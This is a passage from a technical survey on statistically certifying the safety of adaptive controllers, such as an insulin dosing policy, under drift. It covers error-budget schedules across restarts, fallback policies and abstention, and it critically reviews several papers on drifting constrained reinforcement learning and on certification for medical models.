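For ten years of daily episodes, this bound is 0.053 with $A=73{,}000$ and 0.57 with $A=10{,}000$. For e-detectors, $T/A$ itself is a valid bound, because the gambler stakes at most $T$ new units over all epochs combined. If the environment changes $S$ times, at most $S$ alarms are genuine, and by the same reasoning, the expected number of epochs is at most $(1+S)/(1-T/A)$. With three changes and $T/A=0.05$, the bounds are 4.2 expected epochs and 0.21 expected false certificates.

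A lifetime failure bound has to divide a single $\delta$ over all epochs, although nobody knows how many there will be. Since $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, where $\pi$ is the number and not a policy, the operator can give epoch $j$ a total of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$ and divide that in the same way among its updates:

$$\delta_{j,k}=\frac{36\,\delta}{\pi^4j^2k^2}.$$

These shares add up to exactly $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the first update of the first epoch gets 0.018, and the fifth update of the third epoch gets about 0.00008, or about 1/600 of the whole budget. Hoeffding's half-width depends on the share only through its logarithm, so at 1,000 episodes it rises from 0.039 with the whole budget to 0.069 with this smaller share.

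The operator could also number all tests in one sequence across epochs and give test $k$ a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. If every epoch contains just one test, these shares are 64% larger than under the double schedule. But after a first epoch with 100 tests, the next test gets a share of only 0.000003, compared with 0.0046 under the double schedule. The double schedule therefore suits long epochs with many updates, where the operator most needs a quick certificate after a change.

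### Why an alarm may start an epoch

The sum of the shares still limits the probability of failure if each new test uses only data from after the alarm. This holds even though the alarm's date depends on the data and usually follows an unusual run of outcomes.

To see this, let $\mathcal H$ be everything the system has recorded up to the moment when the operator fixes a candidate and the length of its test. This record includes the alarm and whatever caused it. The test's episodes all come later. Given $\mathcal H$, each new cost still lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value is still the candidate's expected cost on that day. Hoeffding's inequality, in the version for dependent data, needs nothing more. So for every possible record,

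$$\Pr(\text{test } (j,k) \text{ passes an unsafe policy}\mid\mathcal H)\le\delta_{j,k}.$$

Averaging over all records gives the same limit without the condition. Records in which test $(j,k)$ never takes place contribute nothing. The union bound then gives

$$\Pr(\text{any false certificate})\le\sum_{j,k}\delta_{j,k}=\delta .$$

The choice of when to restart a test can depend on earlier data without weakening the new test's error bound, as long as that bound holds whatever the earlier data were and the new test counts only data collected after the restart. Similarly, a roulette player who waits for ten reds before betting has the same odds as anyone else, because the bets are only on later spins.

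The tests can overlap, because the union bound doesn't require them to be independent. If another alarm interrupts a test, the operator abandons that test, which can only reduce the chance of a false certificate. The operator can also use an e-process that starts at 1 after the alarm, since Ville's inequality holds conditionally on $\mathcal H$. The operator then doesn't need to fix the test's length in advance.

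The proof also requires the operator to choose the candidate before its test episodes begin, or to search on separate data that the test results haven't influenced. The drift limit $v$ must hold from the first test episode to the end of the certificate, so the proof doesn't cover a second jump during a test.

### Moving the start back to the estimated change

If detection took 85 days, the log already contains 85 days of data from the new environment when the alarm is raised. If the detector also estimates when the change occurred, an operator could avoid discarding these data by backdating the epoch to the estimated date. However, backdating reintroduces selection, because the same outcomes that determine the start of the record then serve as evidence in the test.

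A detector might look for improvement by raising an alarm after 14 days in a row without hypoglycemia. A policy with a 20% daily chance of hypoglycemia has only a 4.4% chance of avoiding it throughout 14 days fixed in advance, so checking those days for a perfect record is a fair test at the 5% level. But a policy with a constant 30% daily chance will also eventually produce a run of 14 good days, after 488 days on average. An operator who backdates the epoch to the first day of that run will always find a perfect record and certify an unsafe policy.

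When the alarm signals a rise in cost, backdating makes the running policy look worse than it is. That error is safe for a fixed limit $c$, but not for a guarantee that the candidate will do better than the running policy, since a candidate can then pass merely because the running policy's costs happened to be high.

The operator can correct for this by giving a share of the error budget to every combination of start date and alarm date that might have occurred. With 3,650 possible alarm dates and 100 possible start dates before each, there are 365,000 combinations. For the fifth update of the third epoch, dividing that update's share among them increases the half-width by 54%. Adding 85 earlier days to a test on 100 new ones reduces the half-width by only 26%, which is not enough to offset the increase from the correction.

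Data from the days between the estimated change and the alarm are better used to choose a candidate policy, which the operator can then test on later episodes. A badly estimated change date then leads to a poor candidate, but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### When certification stops

Shrinking shares of the error budget are harmless in a fixed environment because the log grows. With 100 new episodes per update and shares of $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$, the half-width at update 520 is 0.012. Under drift, however, the smallest allowance, $\frac32\big(v\ln(1/\delta_k)/2\big)^{1/3}$, grows as the shares shrink, and a longer log doesn't reduce it.

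Let $a$ be the room for the allowance, meaning the limit $c$ minus the candidate's observed average. Setting the allowance equal to $a$ and solving for $k$ gives the last update that can pass:

$$k_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{8a^3}{27v}\Big).$$

The table gives the results for $\delta=0.05$, for candidates whose importance weights are all 1 and certificates that cover only the next episode.

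| Room $a$ | $v=0.001$ | $v=0.0005$ | $v=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 520 | 1.5 million | no practical limit |
| 0.2 | 1 | 19 | 3 billion |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For the insulin controller with $c=0.20$, the room for the allowance can never exceed 0.20. With $v=0.001$, the first candidate passes only if its observed average is below about 0.02. The second needs an allowance of 0.202, so it fails even with no recorded days of hypoglycemia. No later candidate can pass either, however good it is or however long the operator collects data.

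Under any schedule for an unlimited number of tests, certification eventually stops, because the shares must shrink towards zero for their sum to stay finite. It can continue for longer if the shares shrink more slowly. Shares of $\delta/\big(2k(1+\ln k)^2\big)$ allow about 2,800 updates instead of 520 with a room of 0.3, but still only one with a room of 0.2. Certification stops sooner if the budget also has to cover restarts. Under the double schedule, a room of 0.3 allows 405 updates in the first epoch, 202 in the second and 135 in the third.

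The most effective remedy is to fix the number of tests, $K$, in advance and give each a share of $\delta/K$:

| Rule for the shares | Tests that can pass with $a=0.2$ | With $a=0.3$ | What $\delta$ covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$, one sequence | 1 | about 520 | The whole life |
| $\delta/K$, with $K$ fixed | 5 | about 444,000 | The first $K$ tests |
| $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$, restored in each epoch | 1 per epoch | about 520 per epoch | One epoch |

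(Both tables and the figures in the text assume $v=0.001$ unless otherwise noted.) A fixed $K$ helps so much because no share of the error budget is reserved for tests that will never happen. But after test $K$, the operator has to stop updating or admit that the guarantee has ended. This limit is reasonable for a device with a known service life.

Updating less often also helps. Daily updates use up 520 tests in 17 months, while monthly updates take 43 years. A failed test uses up a share of the error budget just as a passed one does, so it makes sense to test only candidates that succeeded by a wide margin on the search data.

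Restoring $\delta$ in every epoch lets certification continue but gives up the lifetime bound. This is defensible if someone outside the system reviews it after each change and decides whether it should continue, or if each epoch serves different people. However, an operator who can restart at will can restore the budget whenever it runs low, so a per-epoch guarantee should specify in advance what justifies a restart.

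### Conformal Selective Acting

The method in *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) combines restarts with a lifetime error budget for language models. Khosravi and Huo consider a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and keeps training it on local data. An automatic verifier checks each answer against fixed rules, such as rules on dosage. A contract caps the share of released answers that may fail this check at $\alpha$, and the hospital can withhold any answer.

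The system releases an answer if the model seems confident enough. To measure confidence, it generates five answers to the same question and scores how much they disagree. A grid of 15 thresholds gives the possible limits on this score. Each threshold has its own e-process, which measures the evidence that answers scoring below the threshold fail less often than $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.20$ and a bet size of 0.5, for example, a correct answer multiplies the e-process by 1.1 and a failed one multiplies it by 0.6. The system certifies a threshold when its e-process reaches the reciprocal of its share of the error budget, and always uses the most permissive certified threshold.

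In the version with restarts, each of the $m$ thresholds gets an error budget of $6\delta/(\pi^2mj^2)$ in epoch $j$. The model's own updates need no share of the budget, because the e-processes track the stream of answers from whichever model is running. With 15 thresholds and $\delta=0.10$, an e-process has to reach 247 in the first epoch and about 24,700 in the tenth. At the bet above, that takes 58 correct answers in a row in the first epoch and 107 in the tenth.

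Restarts happen on dates fixed in advance. Each one revokes all certificates, and Khosravi and Huo estimate that the system then needs about 100 to 400 rounds (questions) before it can certify again. They recommend epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or 200 to 500 if training changes the model quickly. The system therefore has no certificate for 5% to 40% of a normal epoch, and possibly for the whole of a short one. This gets worse over time because each epoch receives a smaller share of the error budget. If certification takes 400 rounds at first and then slows in proportion to the paper's theoretical bound, it takes longer than a 1,000-round epoch from about epoch 132 on.

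The system can recertify within a few hundred rounds because the verifier also checks withheld answers, which lets the system learn how a permissive threshold would perform without exposing anyone to it. A dosing controller can't learn this way, because a dose has no outcome until somebody takes it.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the share of failures among released answers stays within

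$$\alpha+\bar\nu_T+\text{a term that shrinks like }1/\sqrt{N_T}$$

at all times $T$, where $N_T$ is the number of answers released so far and $\bar\nu_T$ is an average of the drift allowances that the operator declares for each epoch. With the experiments' setting of $\delta=0.10$, that probability is 80%. The bound concerns an average since the start, so a good early record can hide a bad month.

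The theorem leaves the hardest part of the drift problem to an assumption. Its proof shows that the system is unlikely to certify a threshold before that threshold first becomes safe. To conclude that a certified threshold is still safe, the proof assumes that the highest safe threshold never falls within an epoch. The description of the restart version allows a fall of one grid step, which the proof doesn't cover. Such a fall can make the threshold in use unsafe while it remains certified. The proof also permits epochs that begin exactly when the highest safe threshold falls, but a system with scheduled restarts doesn't detect when that happens.

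In the paper's live experiment, which had eight rounds of training on mathematics problems, the estimated highest safe threshold fell three times, which is reason to doubt the condition. Each estimate came from only 100 problems, so chance may explain some of the falls. Khosravi and Huo regard the condition as approximately satisfied and recommend starting with a drift allowance of zero.

The method had no violations in 480 streams built from eight sets of exam-style questions, 100 streams from five models that trained during the experiment, or 160 streams with deliberately difficult orderings. In four of the five live settings, it released 52% to 91% of the answers at the main limit for each setting. Nine other methods either broke the limit in some settings or released much less.

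These results provide little evidence about drift, however. The first 480 streams consist of repeated passes through the same questions in shuffled order, so their failure rate has no trend. The live streams also use shuffled passes over the recorded answers. The 160 streams with difficult orderings come from 16 settings. Three of these settings use random order, and in nine of the 16 the method released nothing, so it could not fail.

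In the live mathematics experiment, with a limit of 40%, the running failure rate reached 57.7% in at least one stream, but this didn't count as a violation because the theorem's extra term allowed it. In a separate experiment on checking fewer answers, one of 20 streams had a violation when the verifier checked every answer, and six of 20 did when it checked a tenth of them. Khosravi and Huo describe the version without restarts as the deployed one and give no separate results for the version with them, so it is untested whether scheduled restarts protect a system whose safe threshold really falls.

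### Periodic restarts in constrained reinforcement learning

In a constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping an expected cost within a limit. For drifting constraints, researchers have proposed algorithms that restart on a schedule and discard what they learned before. The schedule is based on the total variation budget $B$ for all $M$ episodes.

A rough calculation shows how. In an epoch of $w$ episodes, the system starts from nothing, and its learning errors add up to about $\sqrt w$. With $M/w$ epochs, the total is $M/\sqrt w$. Drift adds a second error, because data from the start of an epoch may be outdated by its end. Each of the $w$ episodes can be wrong by as much as the environment changed during the epoch, which comes to at most $wB$ over all epochs. The two errors are equal when

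$$w=\Big(\frac MB\Big)^{2/3},\qquad\text{with a total error of order } M^{2/3}B^{1/3}.$$

Ignoring constants, this means a restart every 464 episodes when $M=10{,}000$ and $B=1$. If the drift is steady at $v$ per episode, then $B=vM$ and $w=v^{-2/3}$, the same power of $v$ as in the best window for a safety test. The average error per episode is of order $v^{1/3}$, as is the test's allowance.

Ding and Lavaei use two schedules, one for discarding old data and one for resetting the policy. In problems with a finite number of states, where some policy always satisfies the constraint by a known margin, the periods of both schedules are proportional to $M^{2/3}$, and so is the bound on the total constraint violation. If the operator instead knows how much the constraint can change within each epoch, the margin isn't necessary. The bound on violations can then grow like $M^{3/4}$, with lost reward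 growing at the same rate, or like $M^{5/6}$, with lost reward growing only like $M^{2/3}$.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, restart their algorithm every $M^{0.6}/B^{2/3}$ episodes and prove "zero constraint violation". The algorithm aims for a slightly stricter limit, so that surplus safety later offsets the violations made while learning. The guarantee covers the expected total violation over all episodes, so individual episodes can still violate the constraint and some runs can have a positive total. It also holds only when the number of episodes, $M$, is very large. With two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a safety margin of 1, the theorem requires more than $10^{40}$ episodes, so an operator can't cite it for a system that will run for ten years. Such constants are common in theorems about rates,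 and the algorithm did learn to satisfy its constraint in the paper's grid-world simulation.

A second algorithm by Wei and colleagues doesn't need $B$ as an input. It divides the run into blocks, tries a different guess for $B$ in each, and favours guesses that led to high reward without breaking the constraint. The algorithm therefore identifies bad guesses partly by violating the constraint, which is unacceptable where every violation matters.

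*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) counts only excesses over the limit, so good episodes can't offset bad ones, because avoiding a collision doesn't undo an earlier one. Its algorithms allow for change by widening their confidence bounds instead of restarting on a schedule. The total excess is at most of order $\sqrt M+C$, where $C$ measures how far rewards and costs stray from the best fixed reference values, added up over all episodes. A single jump of 0.2 halfway through 1,000 episodes adds 0.2 to the variation budget $B$ but 100 to $C$. If jumps or drift keep the environment away from any fixed reference, $C$ grows in proportion to $M$. Some term like $C$ is unavoidable, because an earlier result shows that no algorithm can keep both lost reward and violations growing more slowly than $M$ when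 the constraints may change arbitrarily.

Even this stricter total is not a lifetime failure bound. A total excess of 464 over 10,000 episodes allows 4,640 episodes in which the expected cost is 0.1 above the limit, whereas a lifetime failure bound limits the probability of even one such episode. The restarts make such episodes likely because the algorithms learn by trying actions. At each policy restart, Ding and Lavaei reset the policy to one that chooses all actions with equal probability, so the insulin controller would pick doses at random every few hundred days.

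Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that, in problems without constraints, forgetting everything at a restart is also wasteful. A standard algorithm with restarts resets its estimate of each action's value to the highest possible value, so that it tries every action again. They instead keep each learned estimate and raise it by the most the true value could have changed under the variation budget. They also replace the fixed schedule with a rule that restarts when recent rewards have fallen far enough to make relearning worthwhile. In two simulated environments, these changes reduced the reward lost by up to 74% and 91%. The timing rule has no proven limit on unnecessary restarts.

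Partial restarts also work for safety tests. Suppose a policy had an upper confidence bound of 0.10 on its cost before an alarm, and the operator knows from physiology that no jump can raise its cost by more than 0.05. After one jump the bound is 0.15, plus $v$ for each episode since. If the limit is 0.20, the policy can keep running under a shorter certificate. This requires no new data and no new share of the error budget, because the old test's confidence already covers it. If the operator can't bound the size of a jump, every certificate must be discarded.

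### The time between the change and the alarm

No division of the budget covers the time between a jump and the alarm, when the system keeps running a policy that has become unsafe. By the earlier estimates for $A=100{,}000$, a jump in the chance of hypoglycemia from 0.10 to 0.50 takes about 85 days to detect. The patient can expect 42 days with hypoglycemia in that time, 25 more than the limit of 0.20 allows. A jump to 0.30 does less harm per day but takes about 409 days to detect, and leads to 41 more days with hypoglycemia than the limit allows.

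The system may also certify new policies during this period, using a window of data mostly from before the jump. The sum of the shares doesn't cover errors in these certificates either, because the jump broke the drift limit. After an alarm, the operator therefore has to withdraw recent certificates along with old ones.

Making $\delta$ smaller doesn't shorten the exposure, and a stricter limit on false alarms lengthens it. The operator can report the exposure separately, as an expected number of unsafe episodes. If a jump to 0.50 happens once every five years and takes 85 days to detect, the system runs an unsafe policy about 4.7% of the time, even if no test makes an error. If the promise covers every episode in which a policy runs, the operator has to add the probability of such a jump to $\delta$.

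## Choosing what runs while no policy is certified

When an alarm or an expiry leaves the system without a certificate, the patient still needs a dose at the next meal. The policy the system runs until the next certificate is its fallback policy, and a guarantee that covers every episode includes the episodes run under the fallback. The fallback also collects the data for the next test, so a poor choice can delay or prevent the next certificate.

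### What supports each option

Expiry is less serious than an alarm caused by a jump. At expiry, the upper bound on the running policy's cost has reached the limit of 0.20, and it then rises by $v$ per episode. With $v=0.001$ a day, an operator who keeps the policy for another 20 days still knows, with the original confidence, that its cost is at most 0.22. The cost may exceed the promised limit, but by no more than 0.02. After an alarm caused by a jump, the drift limit no longer holds, so the old test gives no bound at all. If the detector was set to flag costs above 0.20, the alarm is also direct evidence against the policy, which makes keeping it hard to defend.

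Rolling back to the previous version, the usual response to trouble in software, may not help here because the previous policy's certificate may already have expired. Suppose policy A passed its test with an upper bound of 0.15, which gave it a certificate for 50 days. Policy B replaced it after 30 days, and B's certificate expires 40 days later. By then, 70 days after A's test, A's bound has risen to $0.15+0.07=0.22$, and A has been uncertified for 20 days. An older certificate outlasts a newer one only if its test left more room below the limit. After a jump, A has no more support than B, unless the operator can limit the size of the jump.

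Rolling back makes sense when the last update caused the trouble and the environment has not changed. But an alarm soon after an update could come from either a bad update or a change in the environment.

The evidence for the original safe policy, such as the doctor's first prescription, is usually the oldest of all, even though that policy feels more solid than either of the other options. Feng points out that locking the first approved algorithm isn't safe, because its performance can drift. In the hospital data, the locked model's error exceeded Feng's 0.10 penalty for not predicting at several points during the ten years. In the Yelp data, the penalty was 1 star, and the locked model's error would have passed it about halfway through if the error rose at a constant rate.

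A fallback therefore needs either fresh evidence or a reason to consider it safe that doesn't depend on the log. A rule that withholds the mealtime dose removes that dose as a cause of hypoglycemia, however sensitive the patient has become. The rule also lets blood sugar run high, a harm that this cost doesn't count, so it can be used only briefly. Handing the decision to a doctor relies instead on the doctor examining the patient as he is today.

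| Fallback | Support after an expiry | Support after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | A bound just above the limit, rising by $v$ per episode | None |
| Earlier policy | An older bound, also rising by $v$ | None, unless the jump has a known maximum |
| Original safe policy | Trust from before the system started | The same trust, now in different conditions |
| Conservative rule | A physical or design limit | The same limit, if the jump leaves it intact |
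| Abstaining or a person | The person's usual error rate | The same rate, if the person adapts |

When there are many patients, keeping a few on the fallback is an acceptable way to gather fresh evidence about it. If 5 of 100 patients follow the fallback at all times and costs drift by 0.001 a day, the drift is 0.0002 per fallback episode. The best window is then about 335 episodes, or 67 days, and the total allowance at an error level of 5% is 0.10. A fallback with an observed average cost below 0.10 would pass such a check. Each repetition of the check needs its own share of the error budget, and five patients go without the better policy. A jump invalidates this evidence too, but the operator learns within days how the fallback performs under the new conditions.

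### Learning how often to abstain

In Feng's method, learning-to-approve (L2A), abstaining is an option from the start. A developer proposes a new version of a medical prediction model every month or quarter, and L2A sets how much to rely on each version. Abstaining, for example by referring the patient to a specialist, incurs a fixed penalty $c_{\text{abs}}$ per case, while a prediction incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, depending on how wrong it is.

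L2A searches over a family of approval strategies, each of which divides its weight between abstaining and the versions proposed so far. Three settings control how readily a strategy accepts a new version, how much it relies on upper confidence bounds on past losses, and how strongly it reacts to the latest losses. With all three at zero, the strategy always abstains. Near the other extreme, it approves each new version blindly. A strategy that relies almost entirely on the confidence bounds behaves like a repeated t-test. Ignoring the bounds and following the losses gives MarkovHedge, an existing algorithm designed for hostile environments. No strategy gives weight to a version while its upper confidence bound exceeds $c_{\text{abs}}$ plus a small margin $\tilde\epsilon$.

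All strategies start with equal weight. After each period, L2A multiplies a strategy's weight by $e^{-\lambda\times\text{loss}}$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With $\lambda=1.6$, the average value in Feng's simulations, a strategy whose loss is 0.15 higher than the loss from abstaining loses 21% of its weight relative to abstaining each period. After ten periods, 9% of its initial relative weight remains. Ten quarterly periods take two and a half years, which is too slow for removing a version that has become dangerous, so the confidence bounds have to remove it sooner.

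The guarantee concerns average risk. Let $m$ be the number of strategies, $T$ the number of periods and $V$ the limit on discrepancy from recent periods. If the confidence bounds never failed and each period supplied unlimited data, Feng's theorem would reduce to

$$\text{expected average risk}\le\frac{u}{1-e^{-\lambda u}}\Big(\lambda c_{\text{abs}}+\frac{\ln m}{T}\Big),\qquad u=c_{\text{abs}}+\tilde\epsilon+V .$$

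Here $u$ is the highest risk a permitted version can have in the next period. The classical result for this kind of weighting has the same form with $u=1$, because it assumes that any version could fail completely at any time. With $c_{\text{abs}}=0.15$, ten strategies and 50 periods, the classical bound can't go below 0.30, twice $c_{\text{abs}}$. With $V=0.30$ and no margin, the formula above gives 0.24. The full theorem adds terms for failed confidence bounds and limited data. The operator chooses $\lambda$ so that the result stays below $c_{\text{abs}}+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the accepted excess.

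Always abstaining is one of the strategies and has the same cost in every period, so the search can tolerate reckless strategies such as blind approval. But if the specialists' error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the guaranteed limit rises too. The theorem limits only an expected average, so a bad month can still follow several good ones. In the simulations, $\epsilon$ was 60% of the abstention cost, a generous allowance.

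The simulations covered 50 periods with 75 labelled cases each, and Feng repeated them 15 times. No fixed strategy was best in every scenario. MarkovHedge, for example, did well when shifts followed the t-test's approvals but badly in stable conditions. L2A with twelve strategies did at least as well as the best of the four fixed strategies in all four scenarios. It beat all four when shifts were small but frequent, by moving towards a mixture of settings that none of them used. L2A's abstention rate rose when approvals triggered shifts, held steady under small frequent shifts, and fell in both stable scenarios.

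On the hospital records, a simulated developer retrained the model every quarter on the past two years of data. With an abstention cost of 0.10, blind approval had an average risk of 0.075, while L2A and the repeated t-test both averaged about 0.08. MarkovHedge abstained too often and did poorly. L2A's weights moved steadily towards blind approval, which suited a data set with slow drift. On the Yelp reviews, with a new model every month, the t-test did best and L2A came close. Neither data set contains an abrupt failure that would call for a fallback, so the evidence for how L2A handles one comes from the simulations.

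Updating L2A's weights also requires knowing how every version would have done on every case, including those on which L2A abstained. Many controllers lack this information. It is easy to get when the model predicts whether a patient will survive, because the prediction doesn't change the outcome. Feng excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody sees what would have happened without the treatment. The insulin controller has the same problem.

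### Drift2Act: a bound on the recent past

L2A gradually shifts weight towards abstaining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a classifier whose controller, Drift2Act, switches to handing cases over to people whenever it can't show that the recent error rate is within a limit $\tau$.

At each step, the controller takes a window of 1,024 recent cases and draws some of them uniformly at random for labelling. It draws 8 in quiet times, 32 when unlabelled signals suggest drift or the margin is small, and 64 when the last bound exceeded the limit. The upper bound is the error rate $\hat R_t$ among the $n_t$ drawn cases plus an allowance for chance:

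$$U_t=\hat R_t+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n_t}\ln\frac{\pi^2n_t^2}{6\delta_t}},\qquad \delta_t=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

If $U_t\le\tau$, the model stays in use and the controller chooses among low-cost measures: doing nothing, recalibrating the model's confidence, adapting it to recent inputs, or buying more labels. It weighs each measure's expected benefit under four possible kinds of drift against its cost. If $U_t>\tau$, the controller starts handing cases over at once. It also schedules a rollback to a previously validated version if the last rollback was at least 400 steps ago. If a rollback isn't available, it retrains the model, at most once every 800 steps. Rollback comes first because it restores a version already known to be safe and costs less, at 1.5 units compared with 12 for retraining.

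The controller computes the losses with whichever version is currently loaded. This is worth copying because a restored version must then pass the check on recent cases before it resumes normal operation, even though it was validated earlier.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that at every step $U_t$ is at least the average loss over the window. This is narrower than a bound on "current" risk, which is how $U_t$ is described. The guarantee needs no assumption about drift, because the window is a fixed set of past cases and the controller samples from it at random. For the same reason, it doesn't cover future cases. Labels take 50 steps to arrive, so the algorithm's window ends 50 steps ago and begins more than 1,000 steps ago. If the error rate jumped from 0.05 to 0.50, the window's average loss would take about 390 steps to pass 0.20, even if the controller knew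 every label in the window.

An operator can extend the bound to the next case by assuming a limit on drift. For a model fixed before the window began, with a limit of $v=0.0001$ per step, drift over the average age of the window's cases adds 0.056 to the bound. Allowing for the window's losses being below their expected value by chance adds another 0.038 at an error level of 5%. A bound of 0.20 on the window therefore supports a bound of about 0.29 on the next case. A model retrained on cases from the window would need more caution, because its training included some of the answers.

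The main experiment used three image streams: tissue samples from several hospitals, objects in different artistic styles (DomainNet), and a synthetic stream with added drift. The risk limit was 0.20 and $\delta$ was 0.05. Each cell below gives the total cost, the number of steps with risk above the limit, and the number of steps from the start of the drift until risk was back within the limit.

| Method | Hospitals | DomainNet | Synthetic |
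|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 / 46 / 210 | 4.1 / 63 / 260 | 2.6 / 52 / 185 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 / 3 / 74 | 64.0 / 6 / 110 | 52.0 / 4 / 66 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 / 9 / 96 | 45.0 / 14 / 132 | 36.0 / 10 / 92 |
| Abstain when unsure | 9.8 / 14 / 160 | 12.4 / 27 / 205 | 8.6 / 19 / 148 |
| Drift2Act without certificate | 18.7 / 7 / 98 | 22.5 / 11 / 141 | 16.8 / 8 / 84 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 / 0 / 62 | 29.8 / 1 / 88 | 21.2 / 0 / 58 |

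The figures in every row conflict with the paper's own definitions. For example, a recovery time of 62 steps means that risk was above the limit for 62 steps, so the number of violations can't be 0. Taken at face value, the figures show that the certificate removes nearly all violations and raises cost by about a third.

The certificate's arithmetic is also puzzling. With 64 labels, the allowance for chance is at least 0.31, so a policy would fail the 0.20 limit even if all 64 predictions were correct. The allowance also grows over time, because $\delta_t$ shrinks. At step 1,000, a sample with no errors would need about 370 labels to pass. With the printed formula and settings, the controller would hand cases over from the first step and never stop. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for what the certificate achieves, though the rule of checking a restored version before trusting it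 doesn't depend on these numbers.

Abstaining has drawbacks that a single penalty doesn't capture. Lamaakal and colleagues note that it adds to people's workload and that the cases handed to them may come disproportionately from particular subgroups. The number of people available also limits how many cases can be handed over. If a clinic's two doctors can supervise only 20 patients, they can't be the fallback for 100.

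### Keeping the candidate in staging

With a fallback in place, the operator has to find a replacement without exposing anyone to an untested policy. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) proposes "gated deployment", in which the candidate waits in a staging area while the current policy makes all the decisions. Importance sampling on the current policy's data gives a confidence sequence for the candidate's expected reward minus the current policy's. The operator deploys the candidate once the whole interval lies above zero and discards it once the whole interval lies below.

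The confidence sequence comes from betting, with an extra bet that plain e-processes for costs don't have. For a supposed difference $g$, the gambler's money grows in each episode by the factor

$$1+\lambda_1(w-1)+\lambda_2(wr-r-g),$$

where $w$ is the importance weight and $r$ the reward. The second bet is about the difference itself. The first uses the fact that importance weights have an expected value of 1. If the weights so far have averaged 1.2, the estimate of the candidate's reward is probably too high as well, and a bet on $w-1$ can correct for some of this. In simulations by Karampatziakis and colleagues, leaving this bet out made the intervals wider.

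The test case was a policy that names the digit in an image and earns 1 if it is right. The candidate earned about 0.17 more per image on average. At an error level of 1%, the gate opened after an average of 657 images over five runs. An ordinary A/B test, in which both policies make real decisions, needed 440 images and let the candidate decide half of them. Staging therefore took about 50% longer, but the candidate made no real decisions before the gate opened. If the candidate had been the worse policy, the A/B test would still have let it decide 220 cases.

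These guarantees assume that the data are independent and identically distributed. Under drift, the evidence for a candidate may be months old, as with any e-process, and more of it goes out of date the longer the candidate waits. If the candidate's expected cost is 0.10 below the current policy's for the first 500 episodes of staging and 0.05 above it afterwards, its average advantage since staging began stays positive for another 1,000 episodes.

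The drift limit can repair this by subtracting an allowance from the measured advantage, which can shrink by up to $2v$ per episode. Over 657 episodes with $v=0.0001$, the average allowance is 0.066, so only about 0.10 of the measured 0.17 would count today, and the gate would need more data to open. With $v=0.001$, the allowance is 0.66, which exceeds the measured advantage, so a record of that length can't show that any advantage remains. After an alarm, the staging record has to start again from zero.

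Gating also compares the candidate with the current policy, which is under suspicion after an alarm. The operator should test the staged candidate against the limit $c$ instead.

The policy that collects the data must also sometimes take the candidate's actions. In the digit experiment, it chose each of the ten digits with a probability of at least 1%. A doctor who always gives the same dose, or a rule that withholds it, produces no evidence about a candidate that would give a different one. A controller can therefore abstain for a year without gaining any evidence about its candidates. Where a doctor considers two doses equally acceptable, choosing between them at random keeps the fallback safe and makes the next test possible.

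### One run in numbers

Suppose, for example, that a clinic has 100 similar patients, each of whom supplies one episode a day. The limit on the patients' average cost is $c=0.20$. Apart from jumps, costs drift by at most 0.001 a day, or 0.00001 per episode. The operator uses the double schedule to divide a lifetime error budget of 5% among epochs and updates. An alarm threshold of 7.3 million keeps the probability of a false alarm over ten years below 5%.

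The first policy passes a test on 3,000 episodes of the doctors' dosing, in which the dinner dose was picked at random from two acceptable doses. The policy always gives one of the two, and its other doses match the doctors', so its importance weights are 0 or 2. Its estimated cost is 0.10. The certificate is valid for 3,342 episodes, or 33 days.

After 20 days, the pharmacy switches to a different insulin, and the policy's expected cost jumps to 0.30. The certificate is not due to expire for another 13 days. With the bets used earlier, the detector typically takes about 561 episodes to raise an alarm, which puts the alarm on the sixth day of the new insulin. By then the clinic can expect 168 patient-days with hypoglycemia, 56 more than at an expected cost of 0.20.

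The system goes back to the doctors' dosing, again choosing at random between two acceptable dinner doses. The operator uses the first 1,000 episodes to search for a new candidate and the next 3,000 to test it. Because this is the first update of the second epoch, the test gets a share of 0.0046. The allowance is 0.060 for chance and 0.015 for drift. If the candidate's estimated cost is 0.10, the upper bound is 0.175, and the certificate lasts 2,513 episodes.

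| Stage | Episodes | Days | What supports the doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First certificate, up to the jump | 2,000 | 20 | The first test and the drift limit |
| From the jump to the alarm | 561 | 6 | Nothing |
| Search for a candidate | 1,000 | 10 | The doctors' judgement |
| Test of the candidate | 3,000 | 30 | The doctors' judgement |
| Second certificate | 2,513 | 25 | The new test and the drift limit |

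The patients have no protection for 561 of the 4,561 episodes between the jump and the new certificate. For the other 4,000, their safety depends on doctors who know about the new insulin. Renewal is easier because the candidate's own episodes have a weight of 1. A test on its first 2,400 episodes, with an even smaller share of the budget, extends the certificate by about 50 days if the candidate's average cost stays at 0.10.

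A smaller jump in cost would do more damage because it would take longer to detect. If the cost had risen only to 0.25, even the best choice of bets would have needed about 2,140 episodes to raise the alarm, with 107 more patient-days of hypoglycemia than the limit allows. The expiry date helps here because the first certificate runs out 1,342 episodes after the jump, before the alarm, and the policy would fail a renewal test on the 3,300 episodes since deployment about three times in four.

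All these times are for 100 patients. With one patient, one episode a day, and drift a hundred times slower per day, the same run would take twelve and a half years from the jump to the new certificate.
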